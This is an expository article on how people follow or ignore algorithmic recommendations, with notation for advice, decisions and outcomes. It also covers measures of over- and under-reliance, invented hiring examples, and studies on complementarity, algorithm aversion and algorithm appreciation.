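# How people respond to algorithmic advice, and when an algorithm should give it

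## Who advises, who decides and what can go wrong

Algorithmic advice is a recommendation that a computer program gives to a person, who makes the decision. American courts use it when deciding whether to release a defendant before trial, doctors when choosing tests and treatments, and managers when hiring. A program that predicts better than the person may still fail to improve decisions, because a recommendation can help only when it changes what the person does.

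People compared human judgment with formulas long before they took advice from software. In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about twenty studies that compared clinicians' predictions with those of simple statistical rules, and in every study the rule did at least as well as the clinician. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) reports that experiments in which a person sees a program's prediction and then decides multiplied around 2020, and that most used models that give each case a single label. Researchers now also study advice from language models, which are programs that answer in ordinary prose.

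### The parties and the notation

A company might use a screening tool to help fill its vacancies. The tool compares each application with the records of past employees and marks the applicant "hire" or "do not hire". A manager interviews the applicant, sees the mark and decides. The company is the designer because it sets the rule by which the tool gives or withholds its marks. The tool is the recommender, and the manager is the decision-maker. *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2024) builds a mathematical model around this case, and the notation below comes from that paper.

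| Symbol | Meaning | In the hiring case |
|---|---|---|
| X | What the algorithm takes as input | Application form, test scores, work history |
| U | Private information, which the decision-maker has and the recommender lacks | What the manager learns in the interview |
| R | Recommendation: 1 (act), 0 (do not act) or ∅ (silence) | "Hire", "do not hire" or no mark |
| D | Decision: 1 or 0 | The manager hires the applicant or does not |
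| Y | Outcome, on a scale where more is better | What the company gains from the decision |

The designer controls only the rule f that turns X into R. The manager's decision D depends on R, on U and on other influences, such as a preference for people she gets on with. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) use nearly the same notation for judges in *Man and Machine*. Their U includes a defendant's remorse or gang tattoo, which no database records. They add a noise term for influences such as the judge's fatigue, which affect the decision but carry no information about the defendant. When a judge or manager departs from the advice, an outsider cannot easily tell whether the cause was knowledge or noise. A person and an algorithm may also disagree when they have the same information. *Complementarity in human-AI collaboration* (Hemmer, Schemmer and colleagues, 2025) separates differences in information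 from differences in capability. A radiologist can talk to the patient while a model has only the scan, but the two may also interpret the same scan differently.

A manager's decision about an applicant the tool leaves unmarked (an active decision) can differ from the one she would make if the company had no tool (an unassisted decision). She may read the missing mark as a bad sign, or give unmarked applicants more of her time. Her reaction to any single mark also depends on the tool's whole rule for assigning marks, because "hire" means little if the tool recommends everybody.

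### Potential outcomes and the automation benchmark

Before the manager decides, each applicant has two of what statisticians call potential outcomes. Y(1) is what the company would gain by hiring this person, and Y(0) is what it would gain by not hiring them. The difference, Y(1) − Y(0), is the effect of the decision on this one case. Nobody can observe it, because the company either hires the person or doesn't. The textbook section *8.2 Problem of causal inference* gives the example of a patient who lives another four years on the standard treatment. Her doctors will never learn that she would have died after one year with the new surgery. Similarly, a company sees how the people it hires turn out, but not how those it rejected would have done. Researchers call this gap in the data selective labels.

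Suppose a good employee brings a benefit of 1, any hire costs 0.25, and a rejection brings 0. Then Y(1) is 0.75 for a good applicant and −0.25 for a bad one, so hiring is on average at least as good as rejecting when the chance that the applicant is good is at least 25%.

The automation benchmark applies this test using X alone. Let τ(x) denote the average of Y(1) − Y(0) among applicants whose records look like x. The benchmark recommends hiring when τ(x) is zero or more and rejecting otherwise. If the program made the hiring decisions, no other rule based on X would serve the company better. Someone who also knew U and weighed everything correctly could do better.

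Designers often build this rule and then give its output to a person as advice. McLaughlin and Spiess point out that this treats the recommendation as if it were the decision, D = R. The benchmark maximises the average of Y(R), the outcome if every manager followed the recommendation. But the company's actual result is the average of Y(D), the outcome of what its managers do, and a rule that maximises the first average will rarely maximise the second.

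Because Y(1) does not include R, the notation also implies that a hired applicant would do equally well whether or not the tool recommended them. This assumption fails if, for example, a manager who hires someone against the tool's advice then supervises that person more closely.

### Beating the person and beating both

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, distinguish two standards of success. Human augmentation means that the person with advice does better than the person without it. Human–AI synergy means that the pair does better than the person alone and better than the algorithm alone. Complementarity is the more common word for synergy, and Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026), in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, define it by a single inequality. If L is the error made over a set of cases,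 complementarity holds when

L(pair) < min{ L(person), L(algorithm) }.

Two experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues describe show how much the standards can differ. People trying to spot fake hotel reviews were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with advice, but the program alone was right 73% of the time. When people classified pictures of birds with a program that was also right 73% of the time, they were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with advice, which was better than either the people or the program alone. The hotel result is closer to the average across the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues pooled, where people did better with advice than without it, but worse than whichever of the person or the program was better alone.

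Which standard a designer should apply depends on whether automation is a real option. Augmentation is a sensible goal where law or ethics requires a person to decide. Elsewhere, if the algorithm is more accurate alone than when paired with a person, the pairing is hard to justify on accuracy. Studies that report only the gain over the unaided person can hide this problem. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020) raised this concern about earlier work on AI systems that explain their suggestions, where explanations had raised team accuracy only in settings where the AI alone was better than both the person and the best team.

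Ferrario and colleagues note that a poor decision-maker and a poor algorithm can achieve complementarity by being less bad together than either is alone. Complementarity also does not account for the time and effort the improvement took. Nobody can check it until the true answers are known, so a manager cannot use it to decide what to do about a current applicant.

### Ten applicants

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi separate three questions about a decision aid: how well it predicts, whether it predicts better than people do, and what happens when people receive its predictions as advice. Doing well on one question does not guarantee doing well on the next. An invented example with ten applicants, five of them good, shows how an aid can do well on the second question and poorly on the third.

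| Applicant | Right decision | Manager alone | Advice | Manager with advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | hire | hire | hire | hire |
| 2 | hire | hire | hire | hire |
| 3 | reject | reject | reject | reject |
| 4 | reject | reject | reject | reject |
| 5 | hire | hire | reject (wrong) | reject (wrong) |
| 6 | reject | reject | hire (wrong) | hire (wrong) |
| 7 | hire | reject (wrong) | hire | hire |
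| 8 | reject | hire (wrong) | reject | reject |
| 9 | hire | reject (wrong) | hire | reject (wrong) |
| 10 | reject | hire (wrong) | reject | hire (wrong) |
| **Number right** | | **6** | **8** | **6** |

The tool is right about eight applicants and the manager, on her own, about six. With the tool's help, she is still right about only six. She follows its advice when she feels unsure, which happens with applicants 5 to 8. This corrects her mistakes on 7 and 8, but on 5 and 6 she abandons correct decisions based on what she heard in the interview. She is certain but wrong about 9 and 10, so she ignores the tool's correct advice. If she had also ignored it on applicant 8, she would have been right about only five, one fewer than without the tool.

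Her score can also stay the same while the company does worse. Suppose she follows the advice on 5, 6, 8 and 10 and keeps her own view on 7 and 9. She is again right six times. When she decided alone, she made two mistakes of each kind, but now she turns away three good applicants and hires one bad one. With the invented payoffs above, the company's total falls from 1.75 to 1.25. This is why the model's target is Y rather than the share of correct decisions.

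The manager in the table would do better with a less accurate tool, one that is right about seven applicants instead of eight. Suppose this tool is wrong about applicants 1, 2 and 3, where she is certain and ignores it, and right about the rest. It doesn't mislead her about applicants 5 and 6, as the more accurate tool did, and she still gets 7 and 8 right, so she finishes with eight correct decisions.

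The example assumes that she reacts to both tools in the same way, but three silly recommendations might well make her less willing to follow the other seven. It also shows how easily a designer can claim complementarity. Eight is better than her own six and the weaker tool's seven, but the company could have had eight by letting the stronger tool decide. Once a designer has shaped the advice to suit a person, the fair comparison is with the best rule the algorithm could carry out alone, which is the automation benchmark.

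### Advice followed and advice rejected

When the recommender does send advice, the advice is correct or wrong, and the person follows it or rejects it.

| | Person follows | Person rejects |
|---|---|---|
| **Advice correct** | Correct reliance on the algorithm | Under-reliance |
| **Advice wrong** | Over-reliance | Correct self-reliance |

Rejecting wrong advice guarantees the right decision only when there are two possible actions. A doctor choosing among several diagnoses can reject a wrong one and still choose another wrong one.

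How often a person follows advice is a poor guide to which of these boxes the cases fall into. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) gives the example of an AI that is right two times in three and a person who follows it two times in three. Every decision is right if the person rejects only wrong advice, but just a third are right if the person rejects only correct advice.

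Researchers also disagree about which cases to count. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments. Ten take what the review calls the traditional view, which considers only the advice and the final decision. Ten others also consider what the person would have decided first, and count only cases where the person and the AI initially disagreed. The choice changes the result for the manager in the table, who rejected correct advice twice. That is 25% of the eight times the tool was right, but 50% of the four times its advice could have corrected her. The narrower count is a better measure of what the advice achieved, since agreement with a person who was already right may have changed nothing. But it requires knowing her first decision, and outside the laboratory a manager often sees the tool's mark before she has made one.

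With that knowledge, the pair's accuracy splits into parts. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) writes it as a sum of three terms, which in words are:

share of cases where both are right
+ share where only the person is right × how often she then rejects the advice
+ share where only the algorithm is right × how often she then follows it.

For the manager in the table, this gives 0.4 + 0.2 × 0 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.6. The sum assumes that she never abandons a decision when the advice agrees with it, but people sometimes do. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) analyses clinical studies, including one in which orthopaedists looked for spinal fractures on X-rays. In 16 of the 177 readings where their first judgment and the AI's were both right, their final judgment was wrong.

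The sum also shows why the two error rates are not directly comparable. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) reports that teams answering questions with AI help missed 3.9% of their chances to be corrected, and that wrong advice misled them in 1.7% of the cases they had first got right. Under-reliance has the higher rate, but over-reliance can still cause more errors. If a team starts out right on 80 questions in 100 and the AI could correct it on the other 20, those rates mean about 0.8 missed corrections and 1.4 good answers lost.

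The labels in the grid also depend on hindsight. If a manager knows nothing about an applicant except a reliable tool's score, she is right to follow it. The tool will sometimes be wrong, and her decision then counts as over-reliance even though she had no reason to decide differently. A designer who wants to reduce over-reliance therefore has to ask how much of it people could have avoided with the information they had.

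The errors can also differ in how much harm they do. *Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots* (2025) argues that over-reliance is the graver failure for health workers advised by a chatbot. A worker who rejects a correct answer falls back on her training and her supervisors, while one who acts on a wrong answer may give the wrong dose. The argument holds as long as that fallback is reliable. If her training would have led her to miss a dangerous illness that the chatbot had correctly flagged, rejecting the advice could harm the patient just as badly. In hiring, with the payoffs above, wrongly turning away a good applicant loses three times as much as hiring a bad one, whether the manager followed the tool or ignored it.

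## Describing and measuring how a person responds to advice

A manager who hires an applicant that a tool marked "hire" may have followed the tool, or she may have decided in the interview and barely looked at the mark. We can tell which only if we know what she would have done with a different mark or none. McLaughlin and Spiess build their account of human responses from these "potential decisions", which are analogous to the applicant's potential outcomes.

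### Eight patterns and four response types

For a single applicant, let D(r) be the decision the manager would make after receiving message r. The tool can send three messages, so she has three potential decisions: D(0) after "do not hire", D(∅) after silence, and D(1) after "hire". Each decision is either a hire or a rejection, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible patterns. McLaughlin and Spiess group these patterns into four response types.

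| Response type | D(0) | D(∅) | D(1) | In words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore | reject | reject | reject | Rejects whatever the message |
| Ignore | hire | hire | hire | Hires whatever the message |
| Comply | reject | reject | hire | Hires only on a "hire" mark |
| Comply | reject | hire | hire | Hires unless the mark is "do not hire" |
| Defy | hire | reject | reject | Hires only on a "do not hire" mark |
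| Defy | hire | hire | reject | Hires unless the mark is "hire" |
| Change | hire | reject | hire | Hires on any mark, rejects on silence |
| Change | reject | hire | reject | Rejects on any mark, hires on silence |

The tool sends one message about each applicant, so the company sees only one of the three decisions. Compliance also doesn't mean that the advice changed the decision. A manager complies on an applicant if she would obey either mark. If she would also have hired that applicant without a mark, a "hire" mark doesn't change what she does.

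### The monotonicity assumption

McLaughlin and Spiess then assume that a recommendation can move the manager only towards the recommended action. With a hire written as 1 and a rejection as 0, the assumption is

D(0) ≤ D(∅) ≤ D(1).

A "hire" mark may change a decision only from rejection to hire, and a "do not hire" mark may change it only from hire to rejection. The four ignore and comply rows satisfy this rule, and the four defy and change rows break it.

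Two yes-or-no facts describe the rows that remain. One is the manager's active decision, A = D(∅). The other is her compliance C, which is 1 if she would adopt whichever action the tool recommends and 0 if she would not. Her decision is then

D = R if the tool sends a mark and C = 1;
D = A otherwise.

Monotonicity can fail when the tool marks applicants by an odd rule. If it recommended bad applicants, a sensible manager would do the opposite of what it recommended. If it marked only bad applicants, she might treat any mark as a warning, even one that read "hire". McLaughlin and Spiess also mention managers whose incentives conflict with the company's interests. They regard monotonicity partly as a limit on the rules a designer would plausibly use.

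People sometimes abandon a view that the advice supports. This violates monotonicity only if they are defying the advice. A doctor who looks at a scan twice may change her mind without any advice.

A company could partly test the assumption by assigning marks at random to a large group of similar applicants. Suppose managers hired 30% of those marked "do not hire", 50% of those without a mark and 80% of those marked "hire". The rates rise in the order that monotonicity requires. The reverse order would have disproved the assumption, but the observed order does not prove it, because the rates could still rise this way if some responses were defiant and a larger number were compliant.

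If the assumption does hold, the three rates also give the size of each group. Whatever the mark, managers would hire 30% of these applicants and reject 20%. They would hire another 20% unless the mark was "do not hire", and the remaining 30% only if it was "hire". So they comply on half the applicants, although the company cannot tell which half.

### Always following, confirming and requiring two votes

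Everyday descriptions of how people treat advice can be restated in these terms. A manager who always follows the tool complies on every applicant. A manager who follows it only when it confirms her own view ignores it on every applicant, because she always makes the decision she would have made without it. She can still truthfully report that she often goes along with the tool.

She is easy to confuse with a second manager, who hires only if she and the tool both favour hiring. The advice does change some of this second manager's decisions, but only from hiring to not hiring. She complies with a "do not hire" mark when she favours the applicant, and ignores the mark when she is against the applicant. McLaughlin and Spiess cite interviews in which hiring managers described treating a recommendation as a minimum requirement for considering someone. Campagner and colleagues analyse the same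 rule and its mirror image, under which a favourable view from either the person or the algorithm is enough.

The table uses the ten applicants from the earlier example to show how much the habits differ. The manager's unassisted decisions, the stronger tool's advice and the payoffs are unchanged.

| Manager's habit | When she favours hiring | When she favours rejecting | Decisions that match the advice | Decisions the advice changes | Number right | Company's total |
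|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always follows | comply | comply | 10 | 6 | 8 | 2.75 |
| Follows only advice that confirms her view | ignore | ignore | 4 | 0 | 6 | 1.75 |
| Hires only if both favour it | comply | ignore | 7 | 3 | 7 | 1.50 |
| Hires if either favours it | ignore | comply | 7 | 3 | 7 | 3.00 |

Requiring both votes raises the number of correct decisions from six to seven but costs the company money, because all three remaining mistakes are good applicants turned away. Hiring on either vote also gets seven decisions right, with twice the total. Both habits produce the same rate of agreement with the tool, so a company that tracked only agreement could not tell them apart.

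The manager who wants only confirmation matches the advice on four applicants because it differs from her own opinion on the other six. If the tool's advice fit her opinion on nine applicants in ten, she would match it 90% of the time, and it would still not affect whom the company hired.

*Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026) uses another set of names, based on a simpler comparison between showing a recommendation and withholding it. An "always aligned" decision matches the recommendation whether or not the person sees it, and a "never aligned" decision matches it in neither case. A "yielding" decision matches only if the person sees the recommendation, and a "contrarian" decision matches only if she does not. The manager who wants confirmation makes always-aligned and never-aligned decisions but no yielding ones. These classes show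 whether the advice actually sent changed the decision, but not what an always-aligned person would have done with the opposite advice. A designer considering changing the rule would need to know that.

All of these labels describe a person's response in a single case, so the same person can fall under different labels in different cases. The manager in the original ten-applicant example complied with the tool on applicants 5 to 8, where she felt unsure, and ignored it on 9 and 10, where she was certain. She and the tool agreed on the first four, so her decisions there would have looked the same whether she was complying with it or ignoring it.

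*Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2026) gives some evidence of how much responses can vary. Participants worked through 30 problems with a simulated AI, learned the right answer after each one and then rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10. The doctors among them, who diagnosed patients from lists of symptoms, accepted 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses when their trust going into a problem was high, compared with 8% when it was lower. They rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses when their trust was low, compared with 40% otherwise. But the analysis pooled cases from all participants, so these gaps mix changes within individual doctors with lasting differences between trusting and sceptical doctors.

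### Separating influence from agreement

Agreement with advice is a poor measure of its influence, because people and algorithms often reach the same answer independently. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) reports an experiment that recorded people's beliefs before and after AI advice. In 62.5% of observations, the person's judgement before the advice already matched the AI's recommendation. Someone who ignored every recommendation would therefore have seemed to follow well over half of them. A court that counts how often judges agree with a risk score faces the same problem.

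One remedy is to withhold advice at random and measure how often people match it anyway. *Misplaced Trust* (2020) reports such an experiment, in which people identified animals. Participants who saw no recommendations gave the same answer as the hidden recommendation 50.7% of the time, while those who saw recommendations matched them 84.4% of the time. The difference of 33.7 percentage points is the influence of the advice. If no one rejected an answer because the program recommended it, the recommendations led people to match them in about two thirds of the cases where they would otherwise have differed (33.7 out of 49.3). The comparison is between groups, so it cannot show which answers the advice changed.

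Asking people for one judgement before the advice and another after it gives information on each case and yields several measures. Raees and Papangelis found this two-step procedure in 20 of the 22 experiments they reviewed.

| Measure | How to calculate it |
|---|---|
| Agreement fraction | Share of final decisions that match the advice |
| Switch fraction | Share of cases in which the person changes her first decision after seeing the advice |
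| Relative AI reliance | Of the cases where she was wrong and the advice right, the share in which she switches to the right answer |
| Relative self-reliance | Of the cases where she was right and the advice wrong, the share in which she keeps her answer |
| Weight of advice | (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate) |

Researchers divide by different totals when they calculate the switch fraction. Srinivasan and Thomason count only the cases in which the person's first decision differed from the AI's. If a manager initially agrees with the tool about 80 of 100 applicants and switches to its answer on ten of the other 20, her switch rate is 10% of all cases but 50% of disagreements. Neither percentage shows whether she was right to switch, but relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance do. The accuracy sum in the previous section multiplies these two rates by the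 opportunities for correction and for being misled.

Weight of advice suits estimates on a scale. Suppose the manager puts an applicant's chance of being good at 40%, the tool puts it at 80%, and she settles on 50%. She has moved 10 of the 40 points between her first estimate and the tool's, so the weight is 0.25. A weight of 0 means she did not move, and 1 means she adopted the tool's figure. The measure is undefined when her first estimate equals the advice. An average of 0.5 across a group could mean that everyone moved halfway to the advice, or that half adopted it and half ignored it.

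*Do People Follow AI Advice?* (2026) describes an experiment in which people chose how to invest a pension, received an AI recommendation and could then revise their choice. Nearly a fifth did not revise it. The rest moved only part of the way toward the recommendation, and they also made changes unrelated to it. The paper concludes that accepting or rejecting is a poor description of how advice works. This counts against treating compliance as yes-or-no, as McLaughlin and Spiess do, when the decision is a matter of degree.

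A manager either hires an applicant or doesn't, so her belief can change without changing her decision. With the payoffs used so far, the company should hire anyone whose chance of being good is at least 25%. The manager who moved from 40% to 50% would have hired the applicant either way. Had she moved from 20% to 26% on seeing the tool's 80%, the weight of advice would have been only 0.1, but her decision should have changed. In practice, it might not have. In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) reanalyzed an experiment on predicting re-arrest. Their results support the original researchers' finding that people followed no fixed rule in turning their stated probabilities into yes-or-no predictions. A designer who cares about decisions should therefore measure them directly rather than infer them from stated beliefs.

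### How much reliance would have been right

Switching less often and switching on the wrong cases are different faults with different cures. Guo and colleagues separate them by comparing the person with an ideal decision-maker. They first define a person's reliance level as the share of disagreements in which she chooses the AI's recommendation:

γ = Pr(final decision = AI's recommendation | AI's recommendation ≠ person's own).

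They leave out cases where the two agree, because it is impossible to tell whose recommendation she took. They then calculate four scores. In an invented example, the manager and the tool disagree about 100 applicants. The tool is right for 80% of the 60 applicants with ordinary careers, but for only 30% of the 40 who have changed profession. Because there are two possible decisions, the manager is right whenever the tool is wrong.

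| Score | Whose view prevails | Right on average, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Rational baseline | The tool's every time, the better of the two fixed policies | 60 |
| Actual manager | The tool's for 50 ordinary applicants and 20 career changers | 62 |
| Mis-reliant benchmark | The tool's for 70 applicants, chosen as well as possible | 72 |
| Rational benchmark | The tool's for all 60 ordinary applicants, the manager's for all 40 career changers | 76 |

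Combining their views could gain the pair at most 76 − 60 = 16 correct decisions, and the manager has achieved two of them. She over-relies on the tool, following it 70 times when the ideal is 60. This excess loses only 76 − 72 = 4 decisions, or 25% of the possible gain, which Guo and colleagues call reliance loss. Following the tool on the wrong 70 applicants loses another 72 − 62 = 10, or 62.5%, which they call discrimination loss because it comes from failing to tell good advice from bad. Urging this manager to trust the tool less would therefore leave most of her problem unsolved. She needs help to recognise that the tool is weak on career changers.

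Guo and colleagues reanalysed three published experiments in this way. In one, people used a program to spot fake hotel reviews. The program was so much better than they were that even an ideal decision-maker would have gained little from their views, so the experiment could hardly have found complementarity whatever explanations it tested. Another reanalysis used the law-school admission test questions from *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* had suggested that explanations made people rely on the AI too much. The reanalysis found that people did over-rely, but that this reduced their accuracy very little. Nearly all the avoidable loss came from accepting advice on the wrong questions.

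The size of that loss is uncertain. Each question in such an experiment may be unique, so researchers cannot observe how often the AI is right on questions just like it. For their main results, Guo and colleagues used an upper bound that in effect assumes the ideal decision-maker knows the answers, so the loss they attribute to poor discrimination includes some bad luck. They report that their conclusions held when they grouped similar questions instead, which supports the ranking of the two losses more than their exact sizes.

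Luck also affects the usual definitions of over-reliance and under-reliance, which Fok and Weld (2023) call "outcome-graded" in *In Search of Verifiability*. If the AI predicts that two identical loan applicants will repay and only one does, these definitions count the loan officer as right to follow the advice for one applicant and wrong to follow it for the other. Fok and Weld prefer "strategy-graded" reliance, under which following the AI is appropriate whenever it is expected to do better than the person.

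The two standards can give very different results for the same 100 applicants. An ideal manager who follows the tool on the 60 ordinary applicants and her own judgment on the 40 career changers makes no strategic mistake. The tool will still be wrong about 12 of the 60 and right about 12 of the 40, so a count based on outcomes would record 12 cases of over-reliance and 12 of under-reliance.

Strategy grading is difficult because someone must decide what information the expectation should use. If the manager knows only that the tool is usually better than she is, she should always follow it, and the pair can then never be more accurate than the tool. If she can recognise unusual cases, she should sometimes overrule it. Fok and Weld compare her to a photographer who trusts a camera's automatic exposure except in snow. Outcome grading doesn't require this judgement, and over many cases its results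 add up to the pair's accuracy. It misleads when an employer uses it to blame a person for a single decision, or treats every error it counts as avoidable.

Even perfect reliance is a poor measure of how good the final decisions are. Fok and Weld imagine two people classifying images into 1,000 categories, one 80% accurate alone and the other 50%. Both get advice from an AI that is right only 10% of the time, but its explanations let them see at once whether it is right. Both accept the advice only when it is correct, yet the first person reaches 82% accuracy and the second 55%.

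### More following without better judgement

An experiment on used cars shows why the distinction between reliance and discrimination matters. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) asked 240 people whether the asking prices in online listings were reasonable or too high. Each person judged 16 cars with advice from a language model that was given the photographs and technical specifications. Some people saw only the model's overall verdict. Others also saw a written explanation, the model's separate verdicts from the photographs alone and the specifications alone, or all of these. The researchers chose the listings so that the overall verdict was right 75% of the time.

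They define appropriate reliance as a correct final decision, which makes it the same as accuracy. It rose from 61.8% with only the verdict to 66.9% with the separate verdicts and explanations together. Those two figures alone could mislead a designer, because the breakdown shows that the fuller display did not help people judge the advice.

| | Verdict only | With separate verdicts and explanations |
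|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions | 61.8% | 66.9% |
| Followed the AI when it was right | 67.8% | 77.4% |
| Overruled the AI when it was wrong | 43.8% | 35.4% |

People followed correct advice more often by 9.6 percentage points and wrong advice more often by 8.4 points. Accuracy rose by 5.1 points (0.75 × 9.6 − 0.25 × 8.4) because correct advice was three times as common as wrong advice. If the same total increase in following advice had been spread evenly across correct and wrong advice, accuracy would have risen by about 4.6 points, so better discrimination between the two can account for very little of the gain. The same two shifts would have added 0.6 points with an AI that was right half the time, and lowered accuracy by almost four points with one that was right a quarter of the time.

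When the separate verdicts on a listing agreed, showing them raised the share of correct advice that people followed from 70.8% to 80.0% and cut the share of wrong advice they overruled from 37.5% to 25.0%. When the verdicts conflicted, showing them made almost no difference. But the researchers had made the AI equally accurate in both cases, so people could not use agreement to judge whether the advice was correct.

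Some of the results are weak. The separate verdicts did not raise accuracy by a statistically significant amount, and the AI was wrong on only 16 of the 64 listings. Participants gave no judgement before they saw the advice, so "following" includes decisions they would have made anyway. Displays were assigned at random, however, so the increase in following can still be attributed to the fuller display. Even with that display, people scored well below the 75% they would have reached by accepting every verdict.

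### How a study can change the responses it measures

A manager's response to a mark depends on the tool's whole rule for giving advice, and an experiment sets its own rule. When researchers withhold advice at random, its absence carries no information about the applicant. If a company later withholds advice only when the tool's prediction is uncertain, managers may learn to read its absence as a sign of a difficult case and behave differently from the people in the experiment.

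*Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (Raji and Liu, 2025) models three ways a trial could change a judge's willingness to follow a risk score. She may follow it more readily if she sees it on a larger share of her cases. She may follow it less if it flags so many defendants as high risk that she cannot act on them all, or if she has seen it make mistakes. A researcher influences all three by choosing how many cases get a score, where to set the threshold for "high risk" and which model to test.

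In the model of exposure, the chance that a judge follows a score she disagrees with is b + a × (share of her cases so far that came with a score). Suppose b is 0.3, a is 0.4, and the tool would detain 20 percentage points more defendants than judges do by themselves. If every judge sees scores on a random half of her cases, she follows half of the scores she disagrees with (0.3 + 0.4 × 0.5), and showing a score raises detention by 10 points. If some judges instead see scores on all their cases and others see none, the first group follows 70% of the scores they disagree with, and the effect is 14 points. The trial that randomises cases would therefore understate the effect of a court adopting the tool for all cases. If seeing too many high-risk flags makes judges less likely to follow them, the same trial overstates the effect.

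Raji and Liu also simulated judges with data from a real bail trial, and found that how cases were divided among judges could change the estimated effect as much as tenfold for one group of defendants. The simulation assumed that judges' responses change, so it shows how large the error could be if that assumption is right, but not whether real judges behave that way.

Asking people for a first judgement can also change how they respond to advice. In the re-arrest experiment that Guo and colleagues reanalysed, some participants made a prediction before seeing the AI's, while the others saw the AI's prediction from the start. The original researchers found no clear difference in accuracy between the groups. Guo and colleagues compared each group with what an ideal decision-maker could have achieved in it. They found that participants who predicted first came closer to relying on the AI the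 right amount, but were slightly worse at judging which of its predictions to accept.

This affects how far laboratory results apply elsewhere, because nearly all the experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed used the two-step procedure, which workplaces often skip. Twenty of the 22 also relied on novices. A company that wants to measure influence among its own managers could ask them for a first judgement on a random share of applicants and show them the mark immediately for the rest. If final decisions differ between the two groups, asking for a first judgement has changed how managers use the advice.

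## Finding out why advice is followed or ignored

When a manager overrules an algorithm's advice, her company needs to know whether she had better information or simply distrusted the algorithm. Urging her to trust it would help if she simply distrusted it, but would do harm if she had better information. The company can find out by working out what an ideal manager would do and then looking at how her decisions differ.

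### Combining two sources of evidence

The usual ideal is a person who combines her own evidence with the advice using Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability given new evidence. The rule is simplest in odds. An applicant who is three times as likely to be good as bad has odds of 3, or a 75% chance of being good. Each new piece of evidence multiplies the odds by its likelihood ratio, which is the share of good applicants who show that evidence divided by the share of bad applicants who do.

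final odds = starting odds × ratio for the interview × ratio for the mark

Suppose half of all applicants are good, so the starting odds are 1. The tool marks "hire" on 80% of good applicants and 20% of bad ones, and "do not hire" on the rest. A "hire" mark has a ratio of 4, and a "do not hire" mark has a ratio of 1/4.

| | Applicant A | Applicant B |
|---|---|---|
| Interview (ratio) | Good (3) | Poor (1/6) |
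| Odds after the interview | 3, or 75% | 1/6, or 14% |
| Tool's mark (ratio) | "Do not hire" (1/4) | "Hire" (4) |
| Odds after both | 3/4, or 43% | 2/3, or 40% |

Both chances are above 25%, the threshold at which hiring is worthwhile, so the ideal manager hires both candidates. She overrules the tool on A and follows it on B, whom she would have rejected on the interview alone. The multiplication is valid only if the interview and the mark do not repeat the same information.

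A real manager can give the mark the wrong weight, misunderstand what it means, or reach the right probability and then act on it wrongly. Asking for her probability as well as her decision helps to separate these faults. If she puts A at 43% and still turns him away, the fault is in how she acts on her beliefs.

### Losing confidence after an error

In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) tested whether people abandon an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes. In the first of their five studies, 361 people played the part of a business-school admissions officer. They used information such as test scores and work experience to predict how real past applicants had ranked among their classmates. A statistical model built from the same kind of data also made predictions.

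The researchers randomly divided people into four groups. Three groups went through 15 practice applicants and learned each applicant's true result. One saw how accurate its own forecasts were, another saw how accurate the model's were, and the third saw both. The fourth group had no practice. Everyone then chose whether their own forecasts or the model's would determine their bonus for ten more applicants. The bonus was $1 for each forecast within five percentiles of the truth.

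In all five studies by Dietvorst and colleagues, the model forecast more accurately than people. Yet participants who had seen its forecasts were less likely to choose it than those who hadn't, even if they had watched it beat the human forecaster. This held whether the alternative was their own forecasts or another participant's. The researchers call this algorithm aversion, and their explanation is that people lose confidence faster in an algorithm than in a person who makes the same mistake.

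Some loss of confidence is reasonable, since an error is evidence that a forecaster is less accurate than it seemed. But people who had seen both records had more evidence to support trusting the model than trusting themselves. They also had no private information to justify preferring their own forecasts, whereas a manager who has met the applicant may have some. Because they made one choice for all ten forecasts, the result does not show how often a manager would reject individual marks.

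In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016) described three later studies that also paid people for accurate forecasts. They found that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify its forecasts, even slightly. This approach suits scores better than yes-or-no marks. A company could let managers move a score by a few points and keep most of the tool's accuracy, but managers can only accept or reject a mark such as "do not hire".

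People also resist algorithms for reasons unrelated to errors. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (2025) lists several from earlier research, including the belief that algorithms ignore individual circumstances and the difficulty of understanding how they work. A manager with these objections would resist the tool even before seeing it make a mistake.

### Preferring advice from an algorithm

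Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, reported what looks like the opposite result. They asked 202 people to guess a person's weight from a photograph, showed them advice and let them guess again. The advice was always 163 pounds, one pound below the true weight. It was the average of 415 earlier guesses, so the researchers could truthfully describe it either as other people's estimate or as the output of an algorithm. The average weight of advice was 0.45 among participants told it came from an algorithm and 0.30 among those told it came from other people.

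People showed the same preference when they predicted the chart positions of songs and whom a stranger would find attractive. Other researchers who were asked to guess the outcome of one of these experiments expected people to prefer human advice.

Even so, people who thought the advice came from an algorithm moved less than halfway towards it. Logg and colleagues note that someone who hears one other person's guess should usually move about halfway. The advice here was an average of 415 guesses, which normally deserves more weight than one person's guess. Participants therefore gave the algorithm too little weight, even though they preferred it to human advisers.

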